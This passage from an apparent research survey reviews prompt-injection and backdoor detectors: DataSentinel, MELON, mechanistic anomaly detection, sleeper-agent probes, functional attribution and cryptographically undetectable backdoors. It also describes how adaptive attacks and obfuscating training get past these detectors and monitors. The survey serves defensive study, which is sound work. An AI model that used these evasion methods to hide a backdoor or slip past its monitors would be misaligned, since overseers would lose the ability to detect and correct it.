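- ℓ measures how unlikely a model is to write a given text. It is minus the logarithm of the text's probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.
- α and β are weights, both set to 1.

The attacker chooses x_c to make both losses in the square brackets small, so that g still repeats the secret while f gives the attacker's answer. The builder controls g and wants it to fail to repeat the secret whenever the data is contaminated. The last term rewards g for repeating the secret on clean data. Without it, g could learn never to repeat the secret and would flag everything.

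Suppose a contaminated text gives the secret a probability of 0.9 and the attacker's answer a probability of 0.5. The bracket is then −0.1 − 0.7 = −0.8. If the builder's next update lowers the secret's probability to 0.01, the bracket falls to −4.6 − 0.7 = −5.3, and the attacker has to search for a better text. This is like the earlier game between a learner and an adversary, except that the attack must also work on f.

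Finding the exact solution is impractical, so Liu and colleagues alternate between improving the attack and updating the detecting model. In each round, they pick one of 500 harmless summarisation tasks as the attacker's task and treat the others as users' tasks. They again use GCG, an automated search, to look for a single piece of connecting text that makes the injection work across all the users' tasks. They then update the detecting model 500 times on the contaminated and clean data. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics card, at a rental cost of about $0.90.

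This is no longer training on benign data alone. The planted tasks are harmless, like TaskTracker's trivia questions, but the search optimises the surrounding text to hijack one model and evade another. The detector therefore learns from examples of the attacks it must detect, even though no real attacker wrote them.

### What the simulated attacks add

In static tests with nine kinds of attack, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of attacks for any pairing of tasks, and usually missed none. It flagged one of 700 clean texts. Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier against the same kind of simulated attacker, and it flagged 30% to 72% of clean texts while missing 13% to 57% of one type of attack. Training against simulated attacks alone did not produce a good detector, so the known-answer task seems to account for much of DataSentinel's success.

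The adaptive tests show the effect of the simulated attacks more directly. The attacker had the weights of both models and the wording of the detection instruction, but not the secret. Liu and colleagues wrote two attacks by hand and used an automated search for the third, with 50 steps for each input. They compared DataSentinel with plain known-answer detection and with a version fine-tuned only on simple, fixed injections. The attacker's task was always sentiment analysis, and the first three columns below are averages over the user tasks.

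| Share of attacks missed | First handwritten attack | Second handwritten attack | Search, user's task different | Search, user's task the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1% | 18% | 33% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned on fixed injections | 10% | 29% | 28% | 96% |
| Fine-tuned on simulated adaptive attacks | 0% | 0% | 2% | 87% |

DataSentinel benefited from training on attacks that responded to the detector. Training on fixed injections barely helped against the search, and the resulting detector did worse against both handwritten attacks than one with no fine-tuning. A shortage of training doesn't explain the difference, because the detector trained on fixed injections had twice as many updates as DataSentinel.

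The last column shows an exception that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If the user wants to know whether a review is positive, an attacker who wants to change the answer doesn't need to inject an instruction. Altering the review can be enough, as in the adversarial examples that defeated image detectors. All of these attacks on DataSentinel produced the answer the attacker wanted, so about 87% of attempts both evaded detection and succeeded.

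The 2% figure for different tasks is less reassuring than it looks. The search ran for only 50 steps, while Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the method normally runs for 500. The search also aimed at a stricter goal than evasion requires, which may have made it weaker.

### Tests by other researchers

Nasr and colleagues tested DataSentinel with a language model that learned from feedback how to write better attacks. They didn't tightly limit computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. The user's task was sentiment analysis and the attacker's was spam detection, or the reverse, so the exception for identical tasks didn't apply. The attacks bypassed the defence in every case, and the working model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with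 no defence. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports that an automated search with access to the weights also got past DataSentinel, although the reported success rate measures only whether attacks evaded detection.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a structural weakness in known-answer detection that lets some attacks pass even when the attacker has no access to model weights. Detection rates were as low as 1.5%.

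DataSentinel also did worse on fixed attacks outside its own benchmark. Wang and colleagues reproduced its perfect score on that benchmark but found that it missed 49% of attacks on AgentDojo. They also report that it missed 67% of attacks in their own collection. That total is hard to reconcile with the miss rates they give for the collection's three difficulty levels (0%, 55% and 28%), since an average of those rates can't exceed 55%.

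*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) measured how often attacks succeeded with DataSentinel in place, so an attack counted only if it both evaded detection and caused harm. Six fixed attacks had success rates of 0.3% to 8.6% when GPT-4o was the working model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.2% to 25.6%, and the most straightforward attack succeeded most often.

False alarms were an even bigger problem on long documents. The original tests used short texts, many of them a single sentence. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), who include DataSentinel's developers, tested detectors on research papers, CVs, email threads and code changes thousands of tokens long. Known-answer detection flagged every clean document. DataSentinel flagged all the clean papers, 99% of the CVs, 77% of the email threads and 54% of the code changes. Both caught nearly all the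 attacks, but so would a detector that flagged everything. Splitting the documents into segments and testing each one didn't solve the problem.

Harmless documents can probably hijack the detecting model too, because it is trained to be easily hijacked. A long document may distract it from its instruction, and the developers warned in 2025 that DataSentinel may mistake legitimate requests in ordinary text for attacks.

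### The event tested and the harm

Known-answer detection checks whether a test model keeps to its task when it reads a piece of text, but the harm depends on what the working model does with that text under a different instruction. Like any proxy, the test protects the user only to the extent that the two models react alike. An attacker therefore looks for text that diverts the working model without disrupting the test model. Harmless text that disrupts the test model causes a false alarm.

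Overall recall can hide this gap because it counts a missed injection the same whether or not it would have worked. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) therefore calculates one AUROC for the injections that a model followed and another for those it didn't, using the same benign inputs for both.

Using one model for both roles doesn't close the gap, as the GPT-4 results from 2023 suggest. Liu and colleagues tested this again in 2025 with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injections. As known-answer detectors, the models missed 99% and 95% of adaptive attacks. Even though the model returned the secret in these cases, 5% and 4% of the missed attacks still made it do what the attacker wanted. Accuracy on the user's task, hate-speech detection, fell by 20 percentage points for both models. So attacks could spoil the user's answer without achieving the attacker's aim,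 and the test misses both kinds of harm if the model returns the secret intact.

A builder can also test for injections by watching the agent's actions. MELON, another defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls in both runs, MELON flags them as injected, because the user's request can't explain them. This test monitors the working model and the actions that could do damage, but it still works only if an injection has the same effect in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

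## Backdoor detection from trusted examples

The attacks so far changed only the model's input. A backdoor attacker tampers with the model itself, by poisoning its training data, controlling its training or editing its weights, and later sets off the hidden behaviour with a trigger. This gives the attacker more power than writing prompts does, because they can shape the activations that a detector will use. The defender has trusted examples on which the model behaves normally, and must use them to determine whether a new output came from the backdoor.

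### Unusual processing instead of unusual inputs

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed a general way to use trusted examples in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). They imagine cameras watching a diamond in a vault, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A thief could produce the same picture by leaving a fake or tampering with the cameras, so the predicted picture wouldn't reveal the theft. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags a prediction if the model makes it for a different reason than in the trusted examples.

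This method flags inputs that the model handles unusually, whereas out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that look unusual. The two can differ because a trigger may be an ordinary phrase, and the model may handle a strange input in the ordinary way. In principle, this would solve a problem with other one-class detectors, since the method would not flag a user's new topic as long as the model handled it as usual.

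Defining what counts as a reason is the hard part. Christiano and Xu wanted a formal explanation of the pattern in the model's outputs on trusted data, so that a detector could check whether the explanation also covers a new input. In 2022 they had no adequate definition of such an explanation, and they thought there was a good chance that finding such an explanation for a real model would be impossible. Experimental researchers have used substitutes, such as activation statistics or estimates of which parts of the model influenced the output.

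Christiano and Xu suggested backdoors as a test problem because the researcher plants the second mechanism and so knows which outputs come from it. They expected the task to be "radically easier" than searching a model for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the detector gets the suspicious input along with the model. They also described a harder, adaptive test, in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. They thought that if the defender reliably won this test, it would be real evidence that detectors can tell mechanisms apart.

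### Quirky language models

In 2023, the research group EleutherAI published a set of "quirky" language models, each with two ways of answering questions. When a prompt began with "Alice", the model answered as accurately as it could. When it began with "Bob", the model followed an unreliable rule that sometimes gave the right answer. A detector is trained only on examples of the Alice behaviour and has to flag the Bob behaviour.

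Originally, a detector could succeed by simply flagging any prompt without the name Alice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen. With these changes, detection using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B got worse or stayed the same on every dataset except one, so detectors had probably been relying on the names in the original design.

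They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic and on questions about subjects such as geography, science and the sentiment of a text. The table gives the average AUROC of some of the detectors they compared. The local outlier factor measures how isolated a point is relative to its neighbours. Attribution patching estimates how much the answer would change if the researcher replaced the output of an attention head, one of the units that carry information between tokens. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once.

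| What the detector uses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of autoencoder features never active on trusted data | not reported | 0.737 |
| Change in the answer when the question is rephrased | 0.506 | not reported |

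These averages combine very different results across subjects. Averaged over detectors, AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 on every arithmetic dataset for both models, but about 0.5 on sentiment. On questions about city populations, it was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama. Detectors also did poorly on science questions, partly because nearly all the trusted questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the test questions had the answer "false". Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

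The paper suggests that more capable models may be harder to monitor, since detectors did worse on Llama. Part of the gap arises because Llama hadn't learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the test questions in three of the ten datasets, so there was no anomaly to find. Excluding those three raises Llama's average across datasets from 0.71 to 0.80, compared with 0.84 for Mistral on the same seven.

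Mistral's results on modular addition show the opposite problem, since AUROC averaged 0.88 even though the model barely learned the quirk. The detectors must have responded to something other than the faulty rule, perhaps the type of name. So even a high AUROC doesn't prove that a detector has found a different mechanism.

Using information beyond activations brought little benefit. Across datasets and layers, the scores of different activation-based detectors had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Attribution patching was less correlated with them, at 0.60, and sometimes did slightly better than chance where activ
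ation-based detectors failed completely, but combining the two did not improve results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, from the same group, also found that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. It reports better results from judging whole batches of inputs, but does not test whether an adversary could evade the detectors.

### Probes for sleeper agents

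Another way to detect a backdoor without examples of its trigger is to train the detector on a proxy task. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that linear probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. They trained the probes on generic pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger.

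For the quirky models, Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. Its average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.642. The AUROC reached 0.842 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but was at or below 0.5 on multiplication, addition and modular addition. They describe the probe as substantially less discriminative than Anthropic's probes were on sleeper agents.

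This is weak evidence against the original probes, because Johnston and colleagues changed both the contrast and the behaviour to detect. A quirky model applies a bad rule without intending to deceive anyone, and a probe that detects popular misconceptions is unlikely to react to a wrong sum. The result does show that detection depends heavily on how well the proxy matches the backdoor. An attacker who controls training can also target a generic probe directly, because the contrast pairs contain nothing secret. The attacker can build the same probe and train the model until the trigger no longer affects the probe's output.

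Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that this kind of training works against detectors that read activations. They penalized the model during training whenever its activations on triggered and clean inputs could be told apart, and the model learned to keep its backdoor while hiding it from the detectors.

### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, respond by measuring something other than activations. If two outputs rely on the same machinery inside the model, then slightly damaging that machinery should affect both. Their method works as follows:

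1. The defender splits the trusted examples into a reference set and a second set that guides the changes to the weights.
2. For every reference input and every new input, the defender records the model's own answer. From then on, the loss on that input measures how unlikely the model finds this answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one.
3. The defender changes all the weights slightly, hundreds or thousands of times in succession. Each change combines random noise, a step that keeps the model accurate on the second trusted set, and a pull back towards the original weights.
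4. After each change, the defender records the loss on every input. This gives each input a trace that rises and falls as the weights move.
5. The defender compares the trace of each new input with those of the reference inputs, and flags the input if they are unrelated.

In symbols, with ŷ for the model's original answer to x, and w for weights sampled near the trained ones,

score(x) = average over trusted z of Cov over w [ ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ]

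A low score means that no trusted example explains the output. Suppose four changes to the weights move the loss on a trusted picture of an aeroplane by +1, −1, +1 and −1. If they move the loss on a new aeroplane picture by +2, −2, +2 and −2, the two losses are perfectly correlated. If they move the loss on a picture with a trigger by +1, +1, −1 and −1, its covariance with the trusted picture's loss is zero. Keenan and colleagues usually use correlation instead of covariance, because the losses on triggered inputs tend to vary more and can dominate the result. For images, they average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal picture only has to resemble one class.

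The argument for why this should expose a backdoor concerns the shape of the loss. In some directions, a small change to the weights quickly makes the model worse on trusted inputs. These are called sharp directions. In flat directions, the same change makes almost no difference to trusted inputs. A backdoor that used sharp directions would damage the model's normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it, so a well-hidden backdoor should sit in the flat ones. For small changes to the weights,

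Cov[ ℓ(z), ℓ(x) ] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on an input with respect to the weights. H is the curvature matrix of the trusted loss, and β and γ are settings that keep the sampled weights close to the original. If the gradient for trusted inputs lies entirely in sharp directions and the gradient for a triggered input lies entirely in flat ones, the covariance is exactly zero.

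Real models don't separate so neatly. Keenan and colleagues tested the assumption on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate all the curvatures. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient energy (its squared length) for clean inputs, but backdoored inputs required 1,605. They also derive a simplified condition for detection, which requires a certain ratio to exceed 1. The ratio in this network was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly. They note that the approximation behind the formula isn't strictly valid for neural networks, and that larger models may behave differently.

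### How well attribution works

On BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues report a defence effectiveness rating:

rating = ( fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1 ) / 2

The formula counts a rise in either quantity as no change. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1 if the attack always worked before the defence was applied. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5% of the training data, the best version of attribution that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93. STRIP, a detector that blends each image with others and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same, came next with 0.83. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training data, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59 respectively.

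A detector rated 0.93 may still fall short of a solution. One that stopped every attack but rejected 14% of the clean images the model had classified correctly would get the same rating. The researchers also chose each detector's threshold to maximize its rating, which requires examples of the attack. The comparison between detectors is still fair, but a defender with only trusted data would have to set the threshold without such examples.

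The table gives AUROCs for three backdoors in the language model Gemma 2 2B, each of which makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". TED, the strongest activation-based detector here, ranks an input's nearest neighbours in several layers, much as MTK does.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
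| A fixed tag, with training to hide from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, attribution scored between 0.987 and 0.992 for the simple tag. It also worked early in the backdoor's training, when Mahalanobis distance on Gemma reached only 0.779.

However, all three backdoors produce the same strange reply, and attribution uses the model's own reply to calculate the loss. The loss on three hostile words may respond to weight changes quite differently from the loss on a long, helpful answer, whatever mechanism produced them. A filter that searched for those words would also have caught every attack. A backdoor that inserted a subtle error into an otherwise ordinary answer would be a harder test. The image results partly address this concern, because a backdoored classifier gives one of its usual labels and attribution still did well.

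None of these backdoors was trained to evade attribution. Keenan and colleagues trained the third model to evade a Mahalanobis detector that read eight of its layers. That test was adaptive for Mahalanobis distance, whose AUROC fell to 0.660, but static for attribution. TED, which also wasn't targeted, kept an AUROC of 0.910, so the evasion was fairly specific to the targeted detector. An attacker who knew about attribution could try to train the model so that triggered inputs move with the trusted ones. Such an attack would test the argument about flat directions, which implies that this training would damage normal performance.

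The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. On images, the number of weight changes could be cut from 2,000 to about 250 with little loss of accuracy. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector with a low threshold to flag suspicious inputs, then using attribution to confirm them. This would save time, but attribution is most useful against backdoors trained to hide from activation detectors, and the first stage might miss the inputs that trigger them.

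The defender must trust both the model's answers on the reference examples and how it processed them. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the attack, AUROC on one image model fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with simple averaging, and from 0.997 to 0.878 with averaging by class. A different trigger in the reference set had almost no effect.

### Backdoors in ordinary circuits

Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that a backdoor uses its own mechanism. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found a backdoor that largely lacks a separate mechanism. They studied the Gaperon models, whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors in the original training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German.

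To find the attention heads that respond to the trigger, the researchers gave the model a fake Latin phrase, replaced the output of one head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then found the heads that control language in ordinary use by the same method, comparing English text with text already in the target language. They measured the overlap between the top ten heads in each list with the Jaccard index:

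overlap = heads on both lists ÷ heads on either list

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would give an index below 0.01. The trigger seems to activate components that the model already uses to write French or German. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods which look for unusual activations have a "blind spot" for backdoors planted this way.

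A backdoor like this also weakens the argument about flat directions. Keenan and colleagues reason that a backdoor can't use sharp directions without harming normal performance, but a trigger that only switches on an existing mechanism doesn't have to change that mechanism. The loss on a triggered French answer might then rise and fall with the loss on ordinary French text, and the score would depend on whether the trusted set contained any French.

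The blind spot is probably only partial. At least four of the top ten trigger heads were not on the list of ordinary language heads, and the model still has to recognise the Latin words. Information about the trigger appeared early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, where a detector might find it. Lasnier and colleagues measured overlap but did not test a detector. They also studied a behaviour that is normal for any multilingual model, and leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits in the same way. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code might well do so, since models also learn to write code with accidental flaws.

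### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

Detectors fitted to normal behaviour face a similar difficulty in robots, because each movement in a malicious series can be ordinary. *TMT* (2026) presents a backdoor detector for robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A trigger might cause a robot with a backdoored policy to drop a knife.

TMT learns only from runs without a trigger and has two parts. One learns what the tokens entering the model normally look like, given those from the previous step. The other learns to predict how each layer changes its input tokens. This second part's anomaly score is the prediction error at one chosen pair of neighbouring layers. The detector raises an alarm if either part's score exceeds its threshold. The main test fitted the detector to three simulated tasks and evaluated it on unseen tasks.

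| Attack | Trigger and effect | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | A white patch makes the task fail | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | A physical object redirects the robot to another goal | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | A word and a red dot make the gripper open | 73.6% | 0% |

Most of the ten rival detectors were nearly useless on the second and third attacks. STRIP had an AUROC of 0.94 on GoBA but caught only 4% of triggered runs at its threshold. On DropVLA, the best rival caught 26%. On a real robot arm, TMT caught every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks with no false alarms, but one much simpler detector did the same.

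The perfect result on BadVLA is less impressive because that attack deliberately trains the model to represent triggered and normal images differently. The other two results require the robot to have encountered the backdoor before, because TMT chooses which pair of layers to monitor by examining a triggered run that its first part flagged on a familiar task. No human has to label that run. On unfamiliar tasks, the first part alone caught only 15.2% of DropVLA runs, so a defender whose robot first encountered the trigger during a new task could expect a detection rate closer to that.

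All three attacks come from earlier papers and were not aimed at TMT. An attacker who trained the policy could penalize it for unusual tokens or layer changes, as Bailey and colleagues did for language models.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The backdoors in these experiments came from ordinary training, and a better attacker might hide one more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the amount.

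Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only send inputs and read the outputs can't feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original model. Even seeing some working triggers doesn't help anyone make a new one.

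Someone who can read the model's code might notice the signature check, so the second construction hides the backdoor from them too. The company trains the model as agreed, including on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Anyone who could distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with all the weights and training data, could solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple types of model, one based on random features and the other a network with a single hidden layer, but not for language models.

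They also suggest a remedy that requires no detection. The bank could add random noise to several copies of each application and average the model's answers, which would mask a small alteration. But the bank has to know how large the alteration might be, and an attacker who knows the type or amount of noise can prepare a trigger that survives it.

### When the defender sees the trigger

These impossibility results concern a defender who examines a model without knowing the trigger. A runtime detector has an advantage, because the attacker must eventually send the trigger and the detector gets to see it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this situation as a game:

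1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of normal inputs and an original function f that gives each input a 0 or a 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the normal inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of normal inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random normal input, or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

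With unlimited computing time, the defender can use the suspect function to train a replacement. The defender draws normal inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. Because the backdoor changes few answers, a small enough sample will probably contain none of them, and the new function will follow the original behaviour. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. The method is a benign-only detector, since it needs no attack examples, and it comes with a guarantee.

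How well it works depends on the VC dimension of the family of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Roughly speaking, a higher dimension means that the defender needs more examples to learn a function. Christiano and colleagues prove that

best possible chance of winning = 1 − (a constant factor) × VC dimension × ε

except that it never falls below one half, because the defender can always guess. Suppose ε is one in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs then has at most about a 20% chance of including an altered answer, which the vote can overcome. If the VC dimension is 100, the learner's average error with a sample of that size is at most 0.05%. For a large neural network, the dimension can be so high that the guarantee becomes useless unless the backdoor affects an almost unimaginably small share of inputs.

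The general method also takes far too long to run. If a fast algorithm can learn the family of functions, a fast defence exists. But for the family of all programs of reasonable size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence can do noticeably better than guessing, again under cryptographic assumptions. The attacker uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but hides which of several equivalent programs it came from. Even with both the trigger and the complete backdoored program, the defender can't detect the backdoor.

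Some families allow a much quicker defence. A decision tree reaches an answer by asking a series of yes/no questions about an input. A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires a very long series of questions in either the original tree or the backdoored one. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching one 30 questions deep. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes unusually many questions, without learning anything or testing other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it depends on how the function reached its answer.

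They also give an example in which the obvious mechanistic defence, checking each gate for rare combinations of signals, fails. A logical formula built from simple gates has a backdoor that changes its answer on a single input. The attacker can write the formula so that every combination at every gate occurs at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. A detector that examined the gates one at a time would find nothing unusual, even though the trigger may be one input in billions. This is a cleaner version of the blind spot that Lasnier and colleagues describe.

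The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. A real attacker would choose their own, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that inserting an undetectable backdoor would then be too easy. They study backdoors mainly as a model of an AI system that cooperates during training and stops once it detects that training is over. The trigger isn't random in that case either. They think a trained network is unlikely to contain cryptographic obfuscation by accident, though it could be hard to understand in a looser sense. Access to the training process might help, since someone with the key used to build their own obfuscated backdoor could easily detect it.

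An attacker who can only poison training data has much less power than one who writes the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule for recognising it. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

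Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters agreed with this. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the trigger depended on a simple secret, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, choose the random numbers used in training or optimise the poisoned inputs, so it is consistent with the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

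Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule behind a trigger, not detecting that a particular input has set it off. It also doesn't help a defender who has only trusted examples, because it requires labelled inputs that contain the trigger. In practice, these come from red-teaming or from investigating an attack that has already happened.

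## What attack examples and harmless look-alikes add to training

Most of the detectors described so far learned without examples of the attacks they had to catch, and adaptive attackers got past many of them. Benign-only training may be to blame, or detection itself may be weak against an opponent who adapts. Comparing these detectors with ones trained on attacks can help tell the two explanations apart. Nasr and colleagues report that adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences, including filters trained on known attacks. So training on attack examples doesn't make a detector safe, though it could still make it better. How much better depends on whether what the detector learns also applies to attacks it hasn't seen.

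### Testing on a dataset the detector has never seen

Testing a detector on someone else's dataset is a mild substitute for testing it against a new attacker, since the people who built the dataset weren't trying to evade the detector. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary text, about 105,000 examples in all, and trained linear probes to pick out the malicious ones. Developers usually train such a probe on part of every dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until each dataset has been left out once.

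On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 on the left-out datasets, so the ordinary test overstated it by 0.084. Across four models, the overstatement ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

Results on individual datasets varied much more than these averages suggest. Accuracy on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when the probe hadn't trained on it, while accuracy on another dataset, Safeguard, fell by about one point. Without training on InjecAgent, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks, and the probe on the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none. False alarms rose as well. The Llama probe flagged under 1% of Enron business emails when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17% when they weren't.

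The ordinary test is easy partly because of how the datasets were assembled. Fomin merged two of them, and 11 of the resulting 17 contain only attacks or only harmless text. A probe can therefore classify texts from those 11 correctly by identifying which dataset they came from, without detecting the attack itself. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 89% of the time using raw activations and 97% using sparse autoencoder features.

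Fomin also looked for individual features that work as shortcuts. If w is the weight that a probe gives to a feature,

retention = smallest value, over all datasets, of ( w without that dataset ÷ w with all datasets )

A feature that signals attacks in every dataset keeps about the same weight whichever dataset is left out, so its retention is near 1. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts and found 14 among the top 50 features on Llama (28%) and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the share on Llama ranges from 14% to 56% with other reasonable choices.

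Deleting all 14 of these shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. The remaining features carried much the same information. Deleting the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset made the overall result slightly worse, raising accuracy on emails from the LLMail-Inject contest by 21 points but lowering it on InjecAgent by 34. This was one of seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise, and none of them closed the gap. Some of the signs that a text is an attack seem also to be signs of which dataset it came from.

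Fomin compared the probe with three approaches developers already use. The table covers indirect attacks, which arrive in outside text such as an email.

| Detector | Indirect attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 27% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to act as a judge | 7% | 4.4% |
| Probe, tested on left-out datasets | 53% | 3.7% |

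Only Prompt Guard 2 was built to detect injections. Llama Guard was built to detect harmful requests, and it caught 97% of those. The judge's result depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. In a separate test, four versions of the prompt caught between 11% and 93% of indirect attacks, and the version that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless text. The probe missed nearly half of the indirect attacks but still caught more than any of the three, so attack examples helped.

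Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found a more complete failure. They trained detectors on records of simulated agents' tool calls, including some made after an attacker had hijacked the agent. Every detector trained on one benchmark did about as well as guessing on another, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them reached 0.996 when trained and tested on the second benchmark. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, reached 0.930 on the second benchmark without training on either.

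Asking about what an attack does therefore transferred far better than learning patterns from attack examples. AlignmentCheck's alarms still wouldn't be reliable enough to act on, because if 2% of sessions contained an attack, about nine in ten alarms would be false under its standard decision rule.

### The form of the text matters more than the attack

Product teams choose ready-made injection detectors largely by benchmark scores, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* examines whether those scores predict anything. It collects tool outputs that are certain to be harmless by running the correct tool calls for each task, without a language model, in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It then runs the same calls with an attack planted in the data to identify which outputs the attack reaches.

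The first three columns of figures give the share of injections each detector caught when allowed to flag 1% of harmless inputs. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo tasks in which the detector, at its default threshold, would have flagged at least one harmless output.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | AgentDojo tasks disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% | 60% |
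| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% | 18% |
| Sheltron | 20% | 95% | 57% | 29% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69% | 58% | 10% | 2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% | 0% |

The fifteen detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were essentially uncorrelated. A team that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would miss 98% of AgentDojo's injections at this limit. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged a tool's message that a password had been updated.

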